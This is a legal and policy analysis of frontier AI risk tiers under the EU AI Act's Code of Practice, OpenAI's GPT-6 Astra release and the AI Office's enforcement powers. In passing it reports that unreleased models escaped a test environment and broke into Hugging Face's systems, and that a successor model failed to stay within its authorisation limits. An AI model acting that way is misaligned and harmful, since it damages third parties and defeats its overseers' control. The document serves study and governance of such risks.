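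### OpenAI's tiers for hacking and weapons

OpenAI publishes its tiers in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026. This document is the framework that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires, but in the EU it is only the public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework. The AI Office receives the full text, which may be more precise.

| Tier | Cyber offence | Biological and chemical weapons |
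|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help equivalent to public sources, or material technical help with known methods of attack | Little advantage over public information, or minor help to experts |
| 2 | Substantial help to small organisations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of relevant security flaws | Meaningful help that enables a novice with basic technical training to create a known threat |
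| 3 | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devising and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, producing a biological threat without human intervention |

Before a release, OpenAI runs tests that indirectly measure the abilities in the table. It sets in advance the scores at which a model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule a tier out, but a high score does not prove the model has reached it. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment".

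The document mentions safety margins but gives no size for them. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools or techniques may bring out more. OpenAI has also sometimes treated a model as being in a tier because it could not rule this out. Applied consistently, this practice could be stricter than Alder's 15 points, because doubt alone would put a model in the tier, but it leaves OpenAI to decide how much doubt is enough.

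### How well the tiers meet Measure 4.1

OpenAI's tiers clearly meet the first condition of Measure 4.1, since they describe what a model can do.

The signatories' tiers do less well on the second condition, which is that they must be measurable. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but an outsider could not measure a model against the published version, because it omits the decisive test scores and depends on words such as "many", "hardened" and "meaningful". If a model broke into six out of forty well-defended systems, one tester might call that "many" and another might not. With METR's line of 50% on eight-hour hacking challenges, they could still dispute the choice of challenges, but not whether the model had passed.

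The upper two cyber tiers correspond to the levels "High" and "Critical" in OpenAI's older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that policy, called the High level "pretty vague". It also pointed out that High requires a model to *automate* parts of an attack, although a model could make human hackers far more effective well before then. This objection seems right, because a criminal group that works five times faster with a model's help is a serious problem even if its members still do some of the work themselves.

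Numbers age quickly, which is a reasonable defence of tiers defined in words. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into practice systems, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Alder's line at 50% would have become obsolete in those three months. A company could reasonably keep the description of a tier stable and replace the tests underneath it, but the pace of change is a reason to put the scores in an annex and update it often rather than leave them out.

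OpenAI's biological tier is better than a simple number in one respect, because it compares the help a novice gets from the model with the help available from the tools of 2021. That baseline stays fixed, so OpenAI can't argue that a new model adds little danger because last year's models were already dangerous. Tier 1, by contrast, compares the model with publicly available information, which increasingly includes other AI models.

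The tiers cover the four specified risks unevenly. The two upper tiers for weapons cover only biological and chemical threats, although the specified risk also includes radiological and nuclear ones. OpenAI argues that the necessary nuclear knowledge is classified, that materials such as uranium are hard to obtain, and that nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. METR also leaves radiological and nuclear threats out of its example tier, partly because it expects radiological weapons to cause relatively few deaths. These are good reasons to give the two risks less attention, but OpenAI could still have included them in a tier.

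The document contains no tier for harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it. That may well be true of influence operations, where much depends on who uses the model and at what scale. But Measure 4.1 requires tiers for all four specified risks, so either the unpublished Framework contains one for manipulation or OpenAI does not meet this requirement of the Code. OpenAI does have tiers for loss of control, but it calls them exploratory too, except those for AI systems that improve themselves.

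The third condition requires at least one tier above the one the model has reached. This was easy to meet for biological weapons, because OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent "High" in July 2025 and the "Critical" tier was above that. The condition became a problem for cyber offence in September 2026.

### What other signatories have published

The next table shows four other signatories' policies as they stood in 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, and California's law has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, so the table shows the tiers these companies first set, not their current ones.

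| Company and version | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber offence | How the company measures it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significant help to people with basic technical training; above that, a substantial boost to state weapons programmes | No formal level, only a commitment to study the risk | Tests and expert judgement | Stronger security and stricter safeguards on use |
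| Google, September 2025 | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Help with high-impact attacks that adds severe expected harm | "Early warning" tests | A review of the safety case before external release |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Enabling a non-expert to reliably produce and use a weapon | Enabling a moderately skilled attacker to find valuable new flaws and automate their use | Benchmarks, expert testing and studies of how much the model helps people | No release without appropriate safeguards |
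| xAI, August 2025 | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | No separate limit | The share of restricted requests that the model answers | The limit is a condition for release |

The companies agree more on biological weapons than on hacking. Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI each set a tier at the point where a model gives decisive help to someone who is not an expert. They differ on how much that person already knows and on whether the weapon must be used or only made. Google's tier depends on expected harm as well as ability. The Code allows this, but including expected harm makes the tier harder to measure, because someone has to estimate how many attacks would happen without the model.

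None of these policies sets a test score that marks a dangerous level of ability, so as published, none of those tiers is measurable in the way METR's is. xAI's policy does set a numerical limit, but on how often a model gives forbidden answers with its safeguards on, not on what the model can do. A company may use such a limit in addition to its tiers. The limit alone doesn't meet the first condition of Measure 4.1, because a model that could design a pathogen could still stay within it by rarely giving forbidden answers.

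It is also a weaker limit than it sounds. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, an attacker who tried 14 times would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%

The calculation shows why an average refusal rate poorly describes the risk from one persistent attacker, even though real attempts are not independent and a good filter may refuse some requests every time.

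The third condition has also become harder to meet. When METR wrote its template in August 2025, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had all taken precautions in case their models had reached the first biological tier. Anthropic and OpenAI already had a higher tier in their policies. Google had only one tier for this kind of misuse, so it would have to add another if it decided that a model had reached the first.

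Comparing a published policy with the Code can mislead. Anthropic's 2025 policy has no cyber tier and would not satisfy Measure 4.1, but Anthropic wrote it before the Code applied, and its Framework for the AI Office may have included a cyber tier from the start.

### One company, several documents

What OpenAI says publicly about acceptable risk can depend on the intended reader. When OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The two frameworks overlap, but they differ in three places that affect how much risk the company accepts.

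First, they define severe harm differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework sets the threshold at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These much lower figures follow California's law. California's legislature set a numerical threshold for catastrophe and the EU's did not, but the threshold only determines which risks a company must consider, not how likely those risks are allowed to be.

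The second difference concerns manipulation. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in the Preparedness Framework. A year later, OpenAI included manipulation in its document for the EU, as the Code requires. The document sets no tier for it, which suggests that OpenAI added the heading before working out what to put under it.

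Finally, the Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to change its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). The Frontier Governance Framework does not repeat this clause. The omission may be deliberate, given that the AI Office has since been sceptical of marginal-risk arguments. As a result, the two documents give different impressions of whether OpenAI would relax its safeguards under competitive pressure.

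A company's internal policy can go further than the law or cover other subjects. But the AI Office can hold a signatory to its Framework, while journalists and researchers mostly argue about the internal policy because they can read it in full.

### GPT-6 Astra in the top tier

In December 2025, Axios still described Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe. Nine months later, OpenAI released one.

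On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of tests, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models. On 18 August, the company reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be at that level. By 1 September it had run more tests, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the first model to reach Critical. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

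OpenAI began releasing the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full cyber capabilities.

The Code allows a company to release a model in the highest tier if safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, because a tier describes the model's ability before safeguards. The third draft would have allowed this too, even though its examples of an "unacceptable" tier included a very similar model. But it would have required the company to describe beforehand when it would not proceed. The final Code has no such requirement, so nobody outside OpenAI and the AI Office can compare the release with a stopping point that OpenAI had set in advance.

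The release is harder to reconcile with Measure 4.1. OpenAI's description of Astra is almost a paraphrase of Tier 3 in the table above. If Critical and Tier 3 are the same level, Astra is in the top cyber tier and OpenAI has to define a fourth tier above it, but the May 2026 summary has only three. OpenAI may have added a fourth to the version it files with the AI Office, or may argue that Astra doesn't quite meet the wording of Tier 3, for example because it can't exploit flaws "of all severity levels".

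A fourth tier is hard to imagine, since the third already covers a model that attacks well-defended critical systems by itself. It could perhaps be based on how many such attacks a model can run at once, or how well the model recovers when defenders respond. The 2025 critique said that the Critical level itself sounded "extremely high". Less than seventeen months after publishing that version of the policy, OpenAI announced that a model had reached the Critical level.

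Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Path to Astra, the announcement that the model had reached Critical, has a section on the safeguards that such capabilities require. But as far as the public can tell, OpenAI worked out which safeguards Critical required while it was deciding whether to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the same time.

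The Code has companies outline the safeguards for each tier in advance so that they don't have to invent them after a model is finished. The public summary doesn't link particular safeguards to particular tiers, but METR's template does. For example, its biological tier requires a company to verify that testers have not found a universal way past the filters in thousands of hours of attempts, and it rules out publishing the model's parameters.

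OpenAI's public standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company promised stronger requirements for what this phrase means in practice. According to the critique, the listed safeguards against misuse are sensible, but it is very unclear how much assurance would suffice. Astra's release has made that question more urgent.

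### Risks that arise before release

Restrictions on customers do nothing about a model that causes damage inside the company that is testing it. In July 2026, other unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. (The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about such incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).)

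OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies mainly to models that the company has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from a model circumventing oversight. Measure 4.2 of the Code is broader because it requires a signatory to find the risks acceptable before it continues to develop or use a model. METR's example Framework of November 2025 quotes Commission guidelines under which a model's life begins with the initial large training run, and the duty to assess and mitigate risks continues from then on. A Framework that applies mainly after release would therefore start too late.

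OpenAI seems to have accepted much of this criticism. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged the growing risks of developing and testing models internally. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain kinds of frontier training run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a complete, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this a goal to work towards and doubted that such arguments could yet be as rigorous for AI as in those industries.

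By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety reviews between research, use by its own employees, and release. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training, and it monitors every internal use in which a model can operate tools. It has also held back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

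OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence so far that a signatory will stop when it finds a risk unacceptable. Press reports attribute the delay to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authorisation. This is a loss-of-control risk, for which OpenAI's tiers are mostly exploratory, so the decision probably rested more on the company's judgement than on a published tier. That makes it weaker evidence for the tiers themselves.

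### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 with a pledge to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. The pledge made the policy well known because few companies had publicly promised to stop for any reason. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026.

Critics of such a pledge usually argue that a pause by one company achieves little if its competitors continue. The most capable models would then come from developers that take fewer precautions, and the company that paused would have less influence over the technology and know less about its dangers. Supporters can reply that every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will ever pause.

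Measure 4.2 of the Code has no exception for competition. As a signatory, Anthropic must therefore still stop when it finds a risk unacceptable, whatever its competitors do and even though its own policy no longer includes the pledge. Dropping the pledge didn't breach the Code, because the Code never required a public pledge.

The two documents could still conflict. Suppose Anthropic has a model that gives real help with biological weapons, its filters are not good enough, and a competitor has just released a similar model with no filters. Under a policy without a pledge, Anthropic might decide to go ahead and publish its reasons. Under the Code, it could go ahead only if it also concluded that the risk was acceptable. It might try to justify that conclusion with a marginal-risk argument, but the AI Office's position would make this difficult, and Anthropic would have to explain its reasoning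 in the Model Report.

The duty to stop is thus stricter as written than Anthropic's new policy, but it depends on a word that Anthropic defines. Anyone could read the old pledge and complain if the company broke it. The AI Office can check whether Anthropic's Framework still names a point at which the company would stop, but the public cannot.

### Attempts to score the policies

Researchers have compared the companies' public policies several times, and the companies have mostly done poorly. CSET (2025) summarised assessments from before the Code applied and noted that acceptable levels of risk were "almost universally undefined". In one of the assessments it cited, fewer than half of the companies reported substantial testing for abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism, and those tests appeared to lack validity. CSET concluded that the Code demanded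 considerably more than companies were doing at the time.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) takes a more neutral approach. For each of the Code's safety measures, it collects corresponding passages from companies' public documents. These passages show which measures had precedents in the industry, which helps in judging complaints that the Code asks for something unheard of. But a company can describe a practice well and carry it out badly, so the passages don't show whether it complies.

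*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found in the twelve policies would have scored 52%.

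The exact percentages depend on which criteria the evaluators chose and how they weighted them, so a difference of a few points between two companies means little. The gaps they found in nearly all the policies are more informative. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or specify a capability level at which they would pause development. The final Code requires neither, so a signatory could comply fully with Measure 4.1 and still lose points for omitting both.

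## Who has the final word on whether a risk is acceptable?

A company that has signed the Code may release a model without prior approval once it has judged the risks acceptable. The European Commission can later challenge that judgment, and can restrict the model or have it taken off the market. The company can then go to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final word on whether everyone has obeyed the law. But neither the Commission nor the Court clearly has the power to write a company's risk tiers.

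Four decisions are involved, and different people take them:

1. Independent experts wrote the Code and left the tiers to the companies.
2. The Commission and the AI Board endorsed the Code in August 2025.
3. Each signatory applies the Code to its own models. It sets its tiers and decides whether the risks of a particular model are acceptable.
4. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, judges whether a company has met its duties under the AI Act, and the EU courts can review its decision.

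It is easy to mistake the endorsement of the Code for an endorsement of what companies do under it.

### What the endorsement covered

The Commission endorsed the Code in an opinion of 1 August 2025 (C(2025) 5361), known as the adequacy assessment. The opinion confirmed that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025). In a separate assessment, the AI Board also found the Code an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code*.

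"Adequate" had a narrow meaning. Under Article 56, the AI Office and the Board had to assess whether the Code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. For systemic risk, this meant checking that the Code dealt with all four duties in Article 55. Since Article 55 sets no level of acceptable risk, a code can cover all four duties without setting one. Someone could therefore accept the finding and hold almost any view on whether companies should set the level themselves.

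The opinion also came a day before the duties began to apply, when no company yet had to give the AI Office a Framework, so it cannot have been a judgment on OpenAI's cyber tiers or any other company's. A court would not have to follow it either, because opinions of the EU institutions are not binding under the EU treaties. The Commission also said that it would continue to monitor and evaluate the Code and that the Code might have to change.

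In July 2026, the EU changed who gives this endorsement. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which amends the AI Act, replaced Article 56(6). The AI Office and the Board, which represents the national governments, used to assess codes together. Now the Commission assesses them alone, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". Under the old wording, a negative assessment by the Board would arguably have left a code without the endorsement it needed. The Commission can now disagree with the Board, though it would have to give good reasons.

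### What a signature is worth

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a signatory may *rely on* the Code to demonstrate compliance, but only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity.

Several commentators have credited codes with more than this. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025), an article about policy choices hidden in the rules, states that signatories can use their adherence as a presumption of conformity once the AI Office has found a code adequate. Ebers and AI Frontiers made the same mistake, which Parliament and the Council have since corrected expressly. According to recital 41 of the Omnibus, codes "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". (The recital goes on to confirm that providers may rely on codes assessed as adequate. It cites Article 54(2) for this, a provision on companies' representatives in the EU, and almost certainly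 means Article 55(2).)

The difference matters when the evidence is unclear. With a presumption, the Commission would have to prove that a company had broken the law despite following the Code. Without one, the company can present its adherence as evidence, and the Commission decides how much weight to give it. The Code's objectives acknowledge that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Crowell & Moring therefore advised in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) that the Code "does not provide legal certainty".

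The Commission, by contrast, had promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than other companies would have, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Both descriptions can be right, because signing can give a company an imperfect defence that it would otherwise lack.

Following the Code is probably a stronger defence in practice than on paper. The Commission has found that the Code covers Article 55, so it would struggle to explain how a company could follow every measure and still breach that article. But this helps only a company that has followed every measure. Measure 4.1 requires the tiers to be "appropriate", so a dispute about a tier would also be a dispute about whether the company had followed the Code.

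The Commission set out the practical advantages of signing the Code in its guidelines of 18 July 2025 on the duties of model providers. If a provider has signed an adequate code, the Commission will focus on whether it follows that code. It expects other providers to explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a *gap analysis* that compares those measures with the Code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) likewise warned companies that don't sign to expect closer scrutiny.

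The Commission may have a firmer basis in the Act for rejecting Meta's view of acceptable risk than for rejecting OpenAI's. Meta did not sign the Code, so the Act requires it to show that its own means of compliance are "adequate". Article 55 does not apply that word to the risk tiers of a signatory such as OpenAI. But if officials measure Meta against the Code, as the gap analysis suggests they will, they will have no level of risk to compare with Meta's, because the Code only sets a procedure.

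Signing can also affect a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take account of the commitments a company has made in a code, but doesn't specify whether they should lower the fine or raise it. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* treats them as a possible reason for leniency, but also notes that signatories may face additional penalties for breaking them.

If the AI Office concentrates on adherence, signatories have an incentive to set loose risk tiers, because they write their own. Suppose one company sets a strict cyber tier but fails to introduce a safeguard it promised for that tier, while another sets a loose tier and keeps to it. The stricter company would be in more trouble, even if its model is safer.

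*The AI Act's GPAI Code* proposes several remedies for the general problem. One is a "firewall", under which the Commission would not punish a company for breaking a voluntary commitment that goes beyond the law. Another is a safe harbour for companies that try in good faith to keep their commitments. A firewall would be hard to apply to risk tiers because, without a legal minimum, nobody can tell which part of a tier goes beyond it. A safe harbour seems more workable, because officials would not have to decide how strict a company's rules had to be before asking whether it had tried to follow them.

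### How a disagreement would unfold

Suppose a company like Birch, whose model fell just short of the company's own cyber tier, releases the model without extra safeguards, and the AI Office thinks the risk is too high.

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers over general-purpose models, so a national authority with concerns about a model can only ask the Commission to act. The Scientific Panel can send an alert, and companies that build on the model can complain, including about a failure to mitigate systemic risks. According to a legal analysis in Mondaq (2026), a complaint does not by itself determine the outcome but may give the AI Office a factual basis for opening an inquiry. Article 89 gives members of the public no comparable right to complain, although a cyber-attack might harm them most.

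The Commission can then take the following steps.

| Provision | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess whether the company complies |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model, with access that may include source code | It has consulted the AI Board, and either the information was insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk |
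| Article 93(1)(b) | Request measures to mitigate the risk | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level |
| Article 93(1)(c) | Request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
| Article 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company has broken the rules, ignored a request or refused access, intentionally or negligently |

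A signatory will already have sent the AI Office its Framework and Model Report, so an information request would mainly fill gaps. Officials could ask, for example, for the raw test results or for the tests the company considered and rejected. According to Mondaq, the request must include its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and a warning of possible fines. The Commission sent its first such requests on 29 August 2026.

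If a company's answers to an information request are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself or have the Commission appoint independent experts to test it. It can also skip the request if it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. An evaluation might show that the company's testers missed much of what the model can do, and the company would then have to defend its decision to accept the risk when the facts are worse than its Model Report described.

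A good evaluation needs people who can get the best performance out of a model, and few of them work for governments. In their closing statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 people in total to implement the Act. They also wanted the Commission to pay technical staff much more and recruit them faster, as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had done. The Omnibus amended the Act to require "adequate resources" for the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum.

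The European Commission's next step is to request measures under *Article 93*. The word "request" is misleading, because a company that ignores one can be fined. Strangely, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised a serious and substantiated concern before it can request better safeguards, but it can request that the company withdraw the model altogether as long as this is "necessary and appropriate".

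A court would probably reject the reading that withdrawal is easier to order than a better filter, because the principle of proportionality in EU law normally requires an authority to choose the mildest measure that works. The Commission would be wise to evaluate the model before ordering either measure. In an emergency, though, the looser wording on withdrawal might let the Commission act before it had finished testing.

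Another gap in Article 93 affects risk tiers. Point (a) allows the Commission to request that a company take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU, but it does not mention Article 55, which deals with systemic risk. The legislator may have wanted to make it harder to interfere with a company's risk management, or may have overlooked the point. Either way, the Commission has no explicit power to request that a company correct its tiers merely because they fall short of Article 55.

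Before it requests a measure, the AI Office may hold a *structured dialogue* with the company. If the company offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter under Article 93(3) (the beginning is reproduced on ai-act-law.eu). Disputes about a tier seem most likely to end this way. For example, the company could promise to add identity checks for customers who want advanced cyber functions. This would settle the dispute without the company having to admit, or the Commission having to prove, that the tier was wrong.

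Companies also have the right to be heard. Article 94 refers to the EU's general rules on market surveillance, under which an authority normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before taking a measure. The authority may act sooner if the matter is urgent.

For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, the largest possible fine would be

3% × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

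For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be €3 million, so the €15 million limit would apply. But a fine requires intent or negligence, whereas a request to restrict a model does not. A company that had chosen a defensible risk tier, given its reasons and followed its own rules could argue that it had only disagreed with the AI Office about a vague word, which might help it avoid a fine but not keep its model on the market.

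The Omnibus left these powers over models unchanged, but it gave the AI Office much stronger powers over certain AI *systems*, including applications that a company builds on its own model. For those systems, officials can enter business premises in the EU, question staff and seal records. The AI Office can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. If a company refuses to explain how it chose its cyber tier, the AI Office cannot use these stronger powers to enforce Article 55, but it can request information or access and fine the company for refusing.

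### What the judges would review

A company can challenge a fine or another binding decision in the EU's General Court, normally within about two months. It could probably also challenge a request under Article 93, because ignoring one has legal consequences. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

EU judges would have the most freedom over a fine, which they could cancel, reduce or increase. They would be more cautious about a decision to restrict a model. In technically complex matters, they usually check whether the authority got its facts right, followed the procedure, gave sufficient reasons and avoided obvious errors. They do not usually replace its assessment with their own. If the Commission and the company reached different but reasonable assessments of a cyber risk, the Commission's would therefore probably prevail.

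A lawsuit doesn't suspend the Commission's decision unless the court orders a suspension. Such cases often take more than a year, and leading models stay at the top for a few months at most, so a judgment would settle how to read the Act but would probably come too late to matter for the model in dispute. The company benefits from a similar delay earlier, because its model can stay on the market while the AI Office investigates.

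### Could the AI Office reject a tier, or impose its own?

The answer depends on what the AI Office and the company disagree about. The AI Office would have a strong case if the company had defined no tier for a specified risk or had applied no safety margin, since Measure 4.1 requires both. It would also have a strong case if its own tests contradicted the company's. The question is harder if both sides accept the test results and disagree only about how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

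The Code's wording supports both sides. Under Commitment 1, the purpose of a Framework is "to ensure the systemic risks stemming from their models are acceptable". This sounds like an objective standard, which a company can fail to meet even if it believes otherwise. But Measure 1.1 refers to "the Signatories' determination" of whether a risk is acceptable, and Measure 1.2 calls for more safeguards if the company has not determined that it is. On that wording, the company's own judgment decides whether it has to add safeguards.

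The AI Office could point to three further passages in the preamble to the Safety and Security chapter. Signatories recognise there that

- they must interpret the chapter in accordance with any guidance from the AI Office on the AI Act;
- they must interpret every measure in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- the *precautionary principle* plays an important role where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment.

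The passage on guidance is the most useful of these because it would let the AI Office explain to all signatories at once what makes a tier "appropriate". The Office's position on marginal-risk clauses was a step in this direction. Guidance can't change the Act, and a court could disagree with it, but a company that ignored it would find it harder to claim it had acted carefully.

EU case law also offers some support. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), a drug company challenged a ban on one of its antibiotics in animal feed. The court upheld the ban, although the science was uncertain. It held that public authorities must determine what level of risk is unacceptable for society, and that scientific expertise alone does not justify the exercise of public power. If the judges applied the same reasoning to AI, they would be reluctant to treat a company's view of acceptable risk as final.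 But the Council, which adopted the antibiotic ban, had a clear legal power to do so.

A company could reply that the AI Office has no such power over risk tiers. The drafters removed the references to AI Office guidance on unacceptable risk from the final text. The Act also lists where the Commission may adopt *delegated acts*, detailed rules that supplement or amend a law. The list, which the Omnibus restated, includes the compute threshold and some documentation requirements but nothing under Article 55. The legislator thus allowed the Commission to change which models the duties cover, but not to specify how much risk is acceptable.

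The company could add that it had no way to know the limit in advance. Legal certainty is a general principle of EU law, and it matters particularly when an authority wants to impose a fine. The Code's purpose also helps the company, because the objectives that the Future of Life Institute reproduces include supporting innovation and the uptake of AI as well as a high level of protection.

The AI Office can probably reject a tier that is clearly inconsistent with the state of the art or that the company has not properly justified. Otherwise, the requirement that tiers be "appropriate" would mean very little. It probably can't replace the tier with one of its own, since neither the Act nor the Code provides for this.

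But the second limit is less important than it seems. Although the Commission cannot write "50%" into a company's Framework, after a suitable evaluation it can request the safeguards that a 50% tier would have triggered, or have the model withdrawn. A company could therefore keep its tier and still be unable to sell the model in the EU. After a few such decisions, other companies would have a fair idea of the level of risk the Commission accepts, even if it never published one.

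Critics disagree about whose discretion is the bigger problem. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* argues that ambiguities in the Act give the AI Office substantial freedom to make policy. *Regulating AI Agents* focuses more on the companies, whose wide discretion could weaken the limits on autonomous AI systems. Both concerns are justified, because a vague standard gives power to whoever applies it. The company applies it to every model before release, while the AI Office applies it later and only when it has the time and evidence to intervene.

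### Who could replace the Code

The simplest way to settle the level of acceptable risk would be to write it into the Code. Under Article 56(8), the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate the review and adaptation of codes, especially in light of new standards. The Commission maintains that it cannot amend the text itself, so it would presumably have to appoint drafters again. A stricter version would also need companies to sign it, and those that disliked a common limit could refuse.

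Until July 2026, the Commission could get around such refusals by approving a code through an implementing act and giving it "general validity" in the EU. Nobody was sure what "general validity" meant. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* considered a reading based on German labour law, in which the state can extend a collective agreement to employers who never signed it. On that reading, the Commission could have made the Code binding on Meta.

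The Omnibus abolished the Commission's power to approve the Code by implementing act. Parliament and the Council explained that codes with such limited legal effect did not strictly need this approval. The power still appears in the preamble to the original Act (see Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117*), which can mislead readers who check only that text. The change helps companies that stay outside the Code, because the Commission can no longer extend it to them.

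The Omnibus left Article 56(9) unchanged, so the Commission may still adopt common rules for every provider if a code is late or inadequate. To do so, it would have to involve a committee of member-state representatives, which would give national governments a say.

The Commission can probably still use this power, but this is open to doubt because the power may have lapsed when the Commission found the Code adequate on time. Article 56(6) requires the Commission to keep evaluating whether codes achieve their objectives, and this duty would have little point if a negative result had no consequences. If the Commission found, for instance, that most signatories had set tiers too loose to prevent serious harm, it could declare the Code inadequate and propose common rules.

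Even then, the Commission might not be able to set a common limit, because how much risk the public must accept from AI looks like an essential element of the law, which only the legislature can decide. The Commission would be legally safer if it prescribed only how companies must justify their risk tiers, or which tests they must use, and did not set the level of acceptable risk.

Harmonised standards could also replace the Code. If the EU published one, providers could no longer rely on the Code for the obligations that the standard covered. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes this prospect as a constant threat to the Code.

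No such replacement seems close. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay", but only for high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models. A standard might still leave the decision with companies, since their experts often sit on the committees that draft standards. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that industry involvement in standard-setting could weaken the rules in much the same way as companies' discretion under the Code.

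Parliament and the Council could settle the matter by amending Article 55. They left that article unchanged when they amended the Act in 2026, but they added a more specific rule elsewhere, a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" them. Those words also leave room for argument, but the legislature specified the harm and the result that the safeguards must achieve, which it has not done for cyber-attacks or biological weapons.

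## How has the AI Office used its powers since August 2026?

The AI Office has so far used only its mildest power over models, which is to request information. By 4 December 2026, the date of the latest reports, it had sent two rounds of questions about systemic risk to OpenAI and Anthropic, and at least one round to other leading developers. It had not publicly challenged any company's risk tiers or decision to accept a risk, and there was no report of it restricting a model or imposing a fine.

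### The first requests

Before August 2026, the Commission could only ask developers to cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI had offered it access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities worried EU officials. It had declined to discuss those abilities with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that once the AI Office had its powers, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

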